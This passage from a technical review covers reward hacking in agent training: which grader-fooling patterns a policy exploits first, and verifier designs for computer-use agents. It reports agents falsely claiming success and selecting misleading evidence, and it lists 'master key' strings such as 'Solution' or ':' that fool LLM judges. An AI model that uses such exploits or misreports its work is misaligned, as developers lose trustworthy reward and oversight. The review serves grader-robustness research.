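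1. They submitted each pattern to the grader as the answer to 471 problems and counted how often the grader accepted it.
2. They sampled 4,000 responses from the starting policy and counted how often each pattern appeared.
3. They multiplied the two rates by 256, the number of responses in each training step.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses contained one of these patterns, too few for exploitation to begin within the 300 steps of a run. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. The researchers rotated these shares among the patterns so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how easily the graders accepted it.

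In one case, a grader accepted "{" on 63% of problems. If the policy writes "{" in 1.2% of its responses, the exposure is

256 × 1.2% × 63% = 1.94

About three responses per step contain "{", and the grader rewards about two of them. A pattern that the grader accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of responses has an exposure of 0.69 expected rewarded responses per step, so the policy will probably learn to use "{" first.

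The main experiment had 36 runs with seven graders, including three control runs without planted patterns. The policy exploited the grader in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6 of them, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in only 2. A grader's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related graders, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run.

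No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs, so the "{" example is just above the lowest value at which exploitation occurred. Patterns with higher exposure were also exploited earlier. On a curve the researchers fitted to the 12 first exploits, exploitation would start at about step 140 for an exposure of 1.94 and at about step 70 for twice that exposure.

They also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six of these, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that the one with the higher exposure was weaker on one of the two factors. The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six, within the predicted range of steps. In the other four, they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run delayed exploitation by only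 10 to 20 steps, because the policy found another. A developer who fixes one weakness should therefore recalculate the exposure of the rest.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight tries. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

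The likely reason lies in the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy answers each problem eight times, and each answer counts for its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the grader accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer counts for

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted answer's group-normalized advantage is 2.5 if the grader accepts one answer in eight and 0.7 if it accepts five. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so it has a large influence on the update. On an easy problem, several correct answers also earn rewards, so its influence is smaller. In the first ten steps, an accepted worthless answer counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

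The same reasoning gives a second condition, which is that a pattern becomes more common only if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average response. This may explain the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked pattern. The grader accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

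### How far the exposure audit reaches

The evidence comes from one small policy, one kind of mathematics problem and 14 patterns that the researchers planted. The value of 1.92 applies to those conditions and is not a general safety limit. A larger policy might also produce a new pattern that nobody has audited.

Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern later took over, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once most responses show the first pattern, the grader rewards almost every response in a group at that pattern's rate, and a pattern that it accepts more often can then spread. A developer can allow for this by repeating the audit on saved versions of the policy during training.

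Planting may be unnecessary for agents that report on their own work, because some already claim success after failing. Suppose half of 256 attempts fail, a third of those failures end in a false claim of success, and the grader passes 65% of those claims. The exposure is then about 28. Lyu and colleagues did not test such tasks, and a false claim after a real attempt differs from a lone bracket, so their threshold may not apply. But an agent that already makes false claims would be rewarded for them from the start, without having to discover them first.

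### What a passing result allows

A passing result indicates that the false-positive rate is probably below a stated figure for the listed indicators in the tested forms, but it provides no evidence about unlisted indicators. This is enough to start training on similar tasks with the same grader, while checking the real outcomes of some attempts.

The result also depends on the exact setup. When Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, the share of faults that the model flagged fell from 34–76% to 20–26% across four kinds of fault that did not appear in its input. Any change to the model, the prompt or the software therefore calls for a new test.

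Artificial failures can be easier to recognise than natural ones. A program made Mohammadi's scripted agent stop too early in 50 runs, and the grader model that checked every step flagged 44 of them. When a language model played the agent, it stopped too early in 13 of 60 conversations, and the same grader flagged only 6. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as if it had resolved the case, which never happened in the program's failures. The test cases that fail but display the indicator of success should therefore include real failures by the policy about to be trained.

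A fixed set of test cases cannot reproduce the search that training performs. Ray gave a simple search program access only to the verdicts of deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics and tool calls. In all 100 trials with each checker, the program needed at most four tries to find a wrong answer that the checker accepted. A stricter set of checkers accepted none of the wrong answers, but Ray notes that this result covers only the answers that the program generated. A developer can imitate this search by keeping the cases that the grader wrongly accepted, varying them and testing again.

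## Giving the grader evidence the agent did not write

A grader can't detect a false indicator if nothing in its input contradicts that indicator, as with the unchecked refunds in Mohammadi's experiment. Rewording the prompt doesn't help in such cases, because the grader needs evidence from a source other than the agent's reply.

A developer can provide such evidence in three ways, which the table lists from cheapest to dearest.

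| Source of evidence | What it catches | Cost | When it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and tool outputs from the attempt, compared with each claim | Claims that the record contradicts | More model calls per attempt | The decisive state never appeared in the record |
| A state check written for the task | Wrong values in files, databases and settings, even if the screen looks right | Programming and testing for each application | No program can read the state, or success depends on appearance |
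| A grader that acts in the environment after the attempt | Hidden state for which nobody wrote a check | Often a minute or more per attempt, and an environment kept as the agent left it | Looking would change the state, or the state has gone |

Two unrelated papers from October 2026 are named *VeriCUA*. The one by Google and the University of Hong Kong, which supplied the first section's error rates for a vision-language grader, has a rule that is useful with all three sources. The rule labels evidence as either attested or asserted. A file, a database query or a screenshot taken after an action is attested evidence of what the action did. The agent's completion message is only asserted, and so is a screenshot from before the action, which shows what the agent was about to do. The grader can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can't rely on it alone to conclude that a requirement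 is met.

### Checking the record claim by claim

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a grader for web tasks that they call the Universal Verifier. It works only from the recording, and most of its design concerns how to match screenshots to requirements. Their main rules are:

- Write the criteria from the task alone. A model that writes and applies criteria in a single call tends to fit them to what the agent did.
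- Leave out requirements that the task neither states nor needs. Language models often invent them.
- Keep the criteria independent, so that one early mistake doesn't cost points several times.
- Mark conditional criteria. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when organic are unavailable, only one of the two criteria should count.
- Rate every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and examine the most relevant ones for that criterion. Sending all the screenshots at once buries the evidence, and sending only the last few may omit it.
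- Score the criteria from the action history, then again with the screenshots, which take precedence. Differences between the two scores expose invented claims.
- Search separately for side effects that nobody requested, such as a warranty added to a purchase.

The Universal Verifier reports a process score from 0 to 1, which measures how well the agent carried out the parts of the task, and a yes-or-no outcome, which records whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can earn full process credit and still fail on outcome. Separating the two helps with diagnosis, but training on the process score rewards some attempts that achieved nothing. It also gives the agent a reason to blame obstacles, one of the rewritings that misled graders in *Gaming the Judge*. The grader therefore has to find the login wall in a screenshot before excusing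 the failure.

Rosset and colleagues compared their grader with two earlier ones on 140 attempts labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. WebVoyager's grader receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge, the key-point method described above, selects the most relevant screenshots and does not use the final answer.

| Grader and underlying model | In-house set: false-positive rate | In-house set: recall | Outside set: false-positive rate | Outside set: recall |
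|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 28% | 82% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 26% | 71% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% |

Much of the fall in false positives on the in-house set comes from the newer model, but the older designs lost recall as their false positives fell. The 1% false-positive rate on that set is probably too favourable, because the developers used the set while refining their grader over 32 experiments. The 8% rate on the outside set is a fairer estimate. The outside set's figures imply about 17 successes and 89 failures, of which the Universal Verifier passed roughly 12 successes and 7 failures, so more than a third of its passes were wrong even with a false-positive rate of 8%.

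To compare the grader with people, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. For outcomes in the outside set, kappa was 0.58 between the grader and the annotators, and 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. When annotators then saw the grader's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure. Some had presumably missed a real fault, but a persuasive explanation could also have swayed them.

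Examining the recording more closely helps only up to a point. On the hard subset of OSReward, the collection of labelled attempts described earlier, Google's *VeriCUA* inspected recordings over many steps and was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the best simpler method on the same model. It used about 350,000 tokens per attempt, roughly ten times as many as three simpler graders combined. A single request to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 69.7%. If the recording doesn't show whether a file was saved, the grader has to check the file itself.

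### State checks

A state check is a program that reads the result directly. It might get the contents of a spreadsheet cell from an office application, query a browser's database or parse a saved image. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write such programs for 33 desktop applications, then built 1,000 tasks around them, with about seven checks each.

The checks matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 attempts, while a language-model grader that could request further screenshots matched them on 95. The grader tended to miss errors that are tiny on the screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

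The checks became this accurate only after repairs. Wei and colleagues ran a strong agent on 450 easy tasks and had a language model judge the same results. Its verdict differed from the check's on 159 tasks, and the check was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76, and the checks' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the checks were only about six points better than the language-model grader, which matched people's judgments 79% of the time.

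Google's *VeriCUA* tested a grader without such repairs, in which a model wrote one checking script per task and ran it once. The scripts had false-positive rates of 16.9% on Android tasks, 25.9% on desktop tasks and 21.7% on scientific software. These rates are close to those of a vision-language grader that received only the task and the final screenshot, partly because the scripts often looked for data in the wrong place.

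A developer who writes a state check can avoid most of these errors in four steps:

1. Identify the record that success must change, and note its value before the attempt.
2. Read the record through an account or connection that the agent can't use.
3. Run the check on the untouched starting state, on a correct solution and on several near misses. Only the correct solution should pass.
4. Compare its verdicts with people's on real attempts, and investigate every disagreement.

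How a developer combines the checks also affects what the policy learns. OpenComputer's reward is the share of checks that pass. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the tasks but earned an average reward of 88.4%. Since a completed task earns 100%, its failed attempts must have averaged about 63%. Partial credit gives a weak policy something to learn from, but it also rewards unfinished work. The test software also tries to save the file before checking it, so an agent that forgot to save may pass. If saving is part of the task, the check should run on the file as the agent left it.

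Such programs cannot verify every result. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks because a program could not fully verify them. In a diagram, for instance, a program can confirm that an arrow exists, but often not that it appears to connect the intended boxes. State checks are also impossible when the record is on someone else's server and the developer cannot access it.

### Graders that act after the attempt

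An interactive grader looks for the missing evidence itself, so nobody has to write a check for each task in advance. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, published one in February. It works in three stages and stops as soon as it considers the evidence sufficient:

1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions.
2. If these don't settle the matter, it calls up earlier screenshots.
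3. If doubt remains, it acts in the environment with shell commands, Python code, or the mouse and keyboard.

In one case, the agent had to switch on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. Its click closed the notification panel, so the next screenshot didn't show the switch, and the agent reported success. The grader checked the earlier screenshots but couldn't tell whether the mode was on. It then noticed a notification on the desktop, reopened the panel and found the switch off. Shell commands confirmed this.

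Cui and colleagues report precision, recall and accuracy against human labels, which together determine the false-positive rates. On desktop tasks, the interactive grader's rate was about 11% for attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5% for attempts by the weaker agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A grader that used the same model but saw only screenshots had rates of about 25% and 10%. Removing the interactive grader's mouse and keyboard eliminated most of its advantage, while removing shell and Python access lowered its accuracy by only about a percentage point.

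Displayed indicators of success can still mislead the grader in this design. The grader may stop at the first stage because the final screen looks convincing, which is when a false confirmation message would do harm. A safer rule would allow an early stop only for failures. The summary also omits the agent's plans but keeps the screen descriptions the agent wrote, which it could have invented.

Cui and colleagues used the grader as a reward to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 6,000 synthetic tasks. The model's success rate, measured by separate test programs, rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. It reached 30.5% with ProRe, an earlier interactive grader that relied less on the recording.

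#### Rules for when evidence is enough

Google's *VeriCUA* leaves less to the model's judgment. It first explores the applications, folders and databases, then turns the instruction into a list of requirements. It chooses checks for each requirement, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. Every finding must cite a check, and the software rejects citations to checks that didn't run.

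Fixed rules then decide the verdict. Marking a requirement as met takes one attested reading of stored data, and marking it as unmet takes two separate readings. The attempt passes if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the grader abstains, which counts as a fail.

| Tasks | Vision-language grader: false-positive rate and recall | *VeriCUA*: false-positive rate and recall | Attempts on which *VeriCUA* abstained |
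|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 15.4% and 69.7% | 7.7% and 87.9% | 18% |
| Desktop | 27.9% and 75.0% | 13.9% and 71.3% | 22% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% and 60.0% | 5.4% and 60.0% | 30% |

The desktop figure probably overstates the grader's errors. The researchers attribute about 18 of the 28 false positives on desktop tasks to mistakes by the benchmark's checking programs, and without these the rate would be about 5%. *VeriCUA* rejected about 80% of false completion reports across the three sets of tasks. One of these reports came from an agent that had recorded three clips instead of the single video required, and a query of the phone's media store revealed the mistake.

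On Android tasks, the grader could decide 45% of attempts from the screen alone and 82% when it also had access to stored data, without producing more false positives. A grading pass over one attempt took about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens. The verdicts were not used to train an agent.

#### Learning when to look

The other *VeriCUA*, from a group that includes Tsinghua University, trains its grader to decide what to check and when to stop. A small model called the Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five criteria and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the Probe, investigates the unresolved criteria on the screen for up to 15 steps, and the Judge reassesses. This cycle runs at most twice.

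Whether the Judge reaches a verdict can depend on what evidence it requests. In a task that required notes on every slide of a presentation, GPT-5.4 as the Judge requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained Judge asked the Probe to look for a slide without notes, and a single one was enough to establish failure.

The Judge earned the following rewards in training:

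| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The Judge was penalized 1.0 if it never reached a verdict. If it would be right with probability q without looking further, its expected reward is q − 0.7(1 − q) = 1.7q − 0.7. Checking the environment would give a reward of 0.7 if it always led to the right answer. Checking can raise the expected reward only if q is below 1.4 / 1.7, or about 82%. A Judge that is 85% sure because of a convincing final screen gets a higher expected reward by not checking.

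While an agent trained on its verdicts, the Judge called the Probe to check only 4.28% of attempts. It agreed with the benchmark's test programs 81.4% of the time and wrongly failed 4.6% of successful attempts. The researchers give no false-positive rate, but these figures imply that at least 13% of all attempts were failures that the Judge passed. The share among failed attempts alone must be higher.

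Training on this reward slightly raised the number of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four tries, from 123 to 132 of 280 (43.9% to 47.1%). A reward from screenshots alone raised it to 127. The agent was a small model, and its training differed in many ways from that of Cui and colleagues, so this gain is not comparable with theirs.

#### Checks that would change the answer

Suppose a grader checks whether a customer has received a refund by submitting the refund form again and seeing whether the system refuses. If the agent never issued the refund, the check will issue it. The grader has to read the payment records instead, or run the check on a disposable copy of the system. If it can do neither, it should abstain.

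Cui and colleagues, like the Tsinghua group, rely mainly on instructions to stop their graders from changing anything. Google's *VeriCUA* enforces the restriction in software by permitting only a fixed list of read commands, rejecting arguments that could run other commands, and comparing the relevant stored data before and after each check. Instructions may be enough when a grader works on a copy, but a grader with access to real accounts needs read-only permissions.

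Replaying the agent's actions to recreate the end state does not always work. The Tsinghua group points out that a replay can end differently, and that matching screenshots may hide different unsaved edits. Saving a snapshot of the whole machine when the agent stops avoids both problems, but it cannot capture a live website that belongs to someone else.

Cost is easier to manage, because a developer can have a cheap grader score every attempt and send only its passes to the interactive grader. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed and the cheap grader has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 28%, it passes 9 successes and about 25 failures. The interactive grader then handles about 34 attempts instead of 100. The one success that the cheap grader rejected is lost, but that error does less harm than a false pass.

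### Testing every claim in a run

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, published in November, go further and break a run into separate claims. Their system divides the work among several calls to a language model that share only structured results:

1. One call turns the run into a graph of claims, showing which depend on which. It has no access to any test results.
2. Another writes the conditions that would establish each claim. For the final result, it sees only the task and basic information about the starting state, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something like "the supplied tests pass".
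3. A critic attacks the conditions from both sides. It looks for a case that meets them all although the claim is false, and for one that violates them although the claim is true.
4. Further calls propose a test for each condition, run it on the files the agent delivered, and review whether it really settles the question.
5. An ordinary program combines the results. If only the recorded tool calls support the final claim, it remains unverified.

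The researchers used the system to choose among five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. On 36 tasks, some attempts passed and others failed. The system ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of these, compared with 24 for a method that scored transcripts with the same model. The scoring is somewhat generous, because a task counted as correct if any attempt tied for first place had passed.

The system also helped agents that received its objections while they were still working. With it, they solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. Each configuration ran only once per task. Agents took about ten times as long with the system, and certifying a finished attempt took tens of minutes, compared with about three minutes to produce one. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* does not report a false-positive rate or any results from training on the verdicts.

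In one case, the system found a fault in an attempt that had passed the benchmark's tests. The task was to write a fast function to compute the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of a small matrix. The benchmark checked correctness on only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test discarded the answers. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a 2 × 2 matrix for which rounding made the function's answer wrong. The agent had seen a similar failure in its own stress test and had delivered the code anyway.

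### Evidence that the agent selects

SmartSnap, a method that Cai, Qin and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the agent collect screenshots to demonstrate its success, and a grader judges the attempt from them. Cui and colleagues describe the method as training one policy both to perform a task and to verify it. Collecting the screenshots takes little extra work because the agent has already found the relevant settings and files.

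The environment generates the screenshots, so the agent can't write their contents directly. But the agent chooses which ones the grader sees, and training could teach it to choose misleading ones. An agent that recorded three clips instead of one could submit a screenshot showing only one. For the presentation with missing notes, it could submit only screenshots of slides that have notes. Every screenshot would be genuine, but the selection would have become a new indicator that can suggest success when the task has failed.

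The risk is greatest for requirements that contain "all", "only" or "exactly", because a few favourable pictures can't show that they are met. A developer can reduce the risk by writing the list of requirements without the agent's help and by counting any requirement without evidence as unmet. The grader should also be able to request views that the agent didn't choose. A grader that can do this is interactive again, though it now has a useful guide to where to look.

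### When every measurement can be wrong

All these methods still check indicators that normally accompany success, rather than success itself. A database entry can exist without a refund, and a program can pass its tests and still be incorrect, so a policy could learn to satisfy the checks without completing the task. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that work through screens, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider rewards from observable task evidence easier to audit than general preference labels, but do not assume that such rewards are complete or impossible to game.

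*Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes two checks that relied on the agent's own work. In one task, the agent had to find the document that ranked fifth by similarity to a query. The verifier compared the answer with the agent's own ranking, which was wrong, and passed the attempt. A stronger model in the same system abstained. In a database recovery task, the recovered contents were compared with the database the agent had repaired, and both the verifier and the stronger model passed the failed attempt. The agent did not need to tamper with anything deliberately in either case.

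*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* studies the harder situation in which every measurement indicates success. Its four text-based datasets contain cases where the desired outcome occurred and cases where tampering produced the same readings. To tell them apart, a detector can use the internal representations of a model that predicts the measurements, together with a set of trusted cases known to be free of tampering. The detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. Developers may therefore be able to detect some tampering that gets past every check, but not well enough to do without good checks.

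Some indicators are much harder to fake than others. An agent can write a sentence claiming success with almost no effort, but to fake a payment record, it needs access to the payment system and has to produce an entry that agrees with the customer's balance. A check that can be faked is still good enough for training if the policy will satisfy it by doing the task long before finding a way to fake it.

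Independent checks help because the probabilities of a failed attempt passing each one multiply. Suppose a failed attempt has a 20% chance of passing each of three checks. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three read the same file and the agent has corrupted that file, the chance is still 20%. Requiring three passes also rejects more real successes, since a success that passes each check 95% of the time passes all three only 86% of the time.

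The same multiplication also delays a policy's discovery of an exploit. If a policy produces 256 responses per training step and fakes a particular indicator in 1% of them, a grader that requires only this indicator rewards two or three fakes per step. If the grader also requires a second indicator, which the policy independently fakes in 1% of responses, both fakes occur together in one response in 10,000, or about once in 39 steps. This protection disappears if the reward is the share of checks passed, because training can then reinforce each fake separately. A developer should therefore give no reward unless a response passes every check that guards against faking.

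The advantage is smaller on tasks that the policy almost never solves. On those tasks, a single rewarded fake has a large influence on the update, as with the worthless answers to hard mathematics problems.

Whether two checks are independent depends on what the agent can change. A screenshot, a file read and a database query look different, but they all fail together if the application displays, saves and stores the same wrong date. If a single action by the agent could alter the results of any two checks, the developer should base at least one of them on evidence the agent can't change, such as a copy of the data from before the attempt, a log on another machine or the bank's own record of the payment.

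## Training the reward model to resist the indicator

If the labels are correct, a developer can weaken a reward model's reliance on an indicator by adding training cases in which the indicator and the outcome disagree. In the earlier example they disagreed in 1% of cases, and the best possible model gave a score of 0.84 to an attempt that showed the indicator but looked like a failure. If the developer raises that share to 10% and the model still misreads the outcome in 5% of cases, the indicator is 9 times as likely to show success after a success as after a failure, and the model's reading is 19 times as likely. The odds of success for the same kind of attempt are then 9 to 19, so the best possible model gives it a score of 0.32.

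The crossover is at 5%, where the indicator and the reading are equally reliable. But reaching that point doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the model. The table shows the average reward for a policy that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, before and after it learns to show the indicator every time.

| Disagreement in the training data | Cases to add to 100,000 | Score in the conflicting case | Average reward before | Average reward after |
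|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 5% | About 4,200 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 98,000 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

At 10%, the policy can still triple its reward without doing any more of the task. The gain disappears only at 50%, where the indicator carries no information.

Half of the added cases should be failures with the indicator and half successes without it. If all 10,000 were failures with the indicator, the score in the conflicting case would fall further, to 0.20. But a success without the indicator would score only 0.16 even when it looked like a success, compared with 0.68 for the balanced mix. The reward model would then encourage the policy to keep announcing its successes loudly.

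### Where the cases come from

The edits that produce cases for a crossed test also produce training cases: failures with a confident report, successes with a modest one, and displays that show a false message. The training and test sets should share no tasks or wordings, or the test will partly measure what the reward model has memorized.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for agents that use tools, takes its hard-to-recognise failures from three sources. Some are real mistakes by a range of models. Others are produced by fixed rules that drop a constraint, swap one entity for another or change a budget. The rest are high-scoring attempts with small changes to the assistant's text and none to the tool calls or their outputs. These near misses read as fluently as the originals, so a grader can't reject them for length or formatting.

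If edits to training cases leave traces, the reward model can learn to detect the traces instead of judging success. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score each step of a solution, avoids this by using unaltered text. It takes a later step from the same solution and presents it as the next one. The step is relevant and may be correct in itself, but it comes too early. A developer could do something similar with an agent's closing message by cutting a successful recording before the decisive click and attaching the original message to what remains. This shortens the recording, so the developer should check that the reward model can't identify these cases by length alone.

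Failures are harder to collect for robots. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) compared failures that people produced by guiding the robot's arm by hand with easier-to-collect failures from videos of people and from simulation. It trained Robometer, the reward model from the drawer experiment, on each source. A small number of failures from any source improved the rewards. With more failures, video and simulation came close to hand guidance, but adding still more did not reliably help. The study covered five tabletop tasks on one robot.

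Failures by the policy being trained are the most relevant examples, because they contain whatever that policy has begun to exploit. A developer can collect attempts that the reward model passed, check their outcomes and add the false passes to the reward model's training data.

### Training on false successes

Sun and colleagues took the most direct approach with OS-Shepherd, a reward model for computer-use agents. They deliberately collected more failures than they needed and filtered out runs blocked by something trivial, so that the remaining failures reflected real mistakes. The base model had passed almost everything, and supervised fine-tuning on these data, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, mainly corrected that leniency.

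False successes remained the main weakness after fine-tuning. But when Sun and colleagues sampled several verdicts on the same attempt, the model got many of these cases right some of the time. They collected such cases and trained on them with GRPO, described earlier. These cases suit GRPO because it trains the model on differences within a group of verdicts, so the model learns nothing from a case it always gets right or always gets wrong.

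Training a grader to catch false successes can also make it reject everything. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses a reward that guards against this. Its grader marks each step of a run as correct or mistaken and then gives an overall verdict. On a failed run it earns

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

R_c measures how well the grader avoids flagging correct steps, R_i measures how well it catches mistakes, and V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a run has eight correct steps and two mistakes, and the grader flags one mistake and one correct step but gets the verdict right. If both measures are simple shares, R_c is 7/8 and R_i is 1/2, so the reward is 0.7 × (7/8 × 1/2) + 0.3, or about 0.61. A grader that flagged all ten steps would have an R_c of zero, and one that flagged nothing would have an R_i of zero, so either would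 earn only the 0.3 for correctly calling the run a failure. A weak grader may catch no mistakes at first, and without the verdict term, every answer in the group would then earn zero and training could not begin.

On successful runs, a simpler rule replaces the product and gives the 0.7 only if the grader marks every step as correct. The training data therefore has to include successful runs, because the grader learns from them when not to mark a step as incorrect.

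### Pairs that isolate the cause

Most research on indicators in reward models concerns chat answers, where the usual indicators are length and style. Three methods from this research use techniques that would also work on claims of success.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, distinguish qualities that depend on the prompt from artifacts that belong to the answer alone, such as its length or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary training can't always separate them. If the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, a model can be right 80% of the time by counting words. Their remedy borrows answers from other prompts:

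1. Take a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and add the two answers from each of two other prompts, chosen at random.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own answers with each of the four borrowed ones, and label the prompt's own answer as the winner. This gives eight pairs.
3. Pair the borrowed answers with each other and label all six pairs as ties.
4. Keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets clearly wrong.

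A long answer now loses whenever it was written for a different prompt, so length stops predicting the winner. To test the method, the researchers planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in a tenth of the preferred answers. When they used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, the one trained with answers borrowed from other prompts was less likely to pick answers containing the phrase. However, its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

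Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the answers themselves. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the answer to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model must prefer the better version. Pairs of answers to an unrelated question serve as ties. If D is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, and σ(D) = 1/(1 + exp(−D)) is the Bradley-Terry probability, each tie adds this penalty:

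−½ × [ln σ(D) + ln σ(−D)]

The penalty for a tie is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.81 when they differ by 1 and 1.13 when they differ by 2. For small differences D, it is close to 0.69 + D²/8, so a tie acts as a squared penalty on the difference. Crome needs no list of indicators, since the language model changes only the attributes that matter. Even so, every version trained with ties was more robust than a version trained on preferences alone.

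*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the pairs unchanged but adjusts how much each one counts. During training, it compares the preferred answer's scoring lead over the rejected one with its lead after simple rules have neutralised formatting, tone or wordiness. A pair's weight is 1 minus the change in the lead, with a further deduction if the preference flips and a minimum weight of 0.1. If the lead falls from 1.2 to 0.5 when the formatting is neutralised, the pair counts for 0.3. The weights need to be updated as the model learns. Accuracy was 69.0% with ordinary training, 66.4% with weights calculated once before training, and 73.1% with continually updated weights.

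| Method | Benchmark accuracy, ordinary and new | Indicators in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | 80.6% and 84.2% | Length, a planted opening phrase |
| Crome | 81.2% and 87.8% | Paraphrase, added irrelevant text, code or comments |
| DynaCF | 69.0% and 73.1% | Formatting, tone, wordiness, stock phrases |

RRM and Crome used the same base model and benchmark but different training data. When Srivastava and colleagues trained both on the same data, RRM reached 82.5% and Crome 87.8%. DynaCF's figures come from a smaller model and a different benchmark, so they are not comparable with the others. None of these methods was tested on false claims that a task is done. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise targets length and style.

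RRM would probably do little against such claims. "I have booked the hot spring package in Beppu" is specific to its prompt, so a model can learn to reject borrowed claims by checking whether they are on topic. RRM would even rank a false claim about the right hotel above a borrowed answer, because it treats the prompt's rejected answer as still acceptable. DynaCF reduces the weight of pairs that depend on the claim, but if nearly every success in the data carries one, nearly all the weights fall together and the correlation remains.

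Crome's two kinds of training pair can be adapted more easily. For the first kind, a developer would keep the report, undo the work, and train the reward model to prefer the version in which the work was done. For the second, the developer would keep the outcome, change only the report, and label the pair a tie. The model would then learn to score an honestly reported failure the same as a failure falsely reported as a success. This would remove the reward for lying without rewarding honesty. To reward honesty, the developer could label the honest report as the winner instead.

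### One token to fool a grader

A policy can also earn reward with text that makes no attempt at the task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the policy's solutions to problems yes or no by comparing them with reference answers. The policy's responses shrank to phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the grader kept accepting them.

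They turned this into an attack with ten fixed responses, which they call master keys. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems. Every acceptance is a false positive, because none of these responses answers a question.

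| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Earlier 7B grader trained for this task | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Retrained 7B grader | 0.1% | 2.9% |

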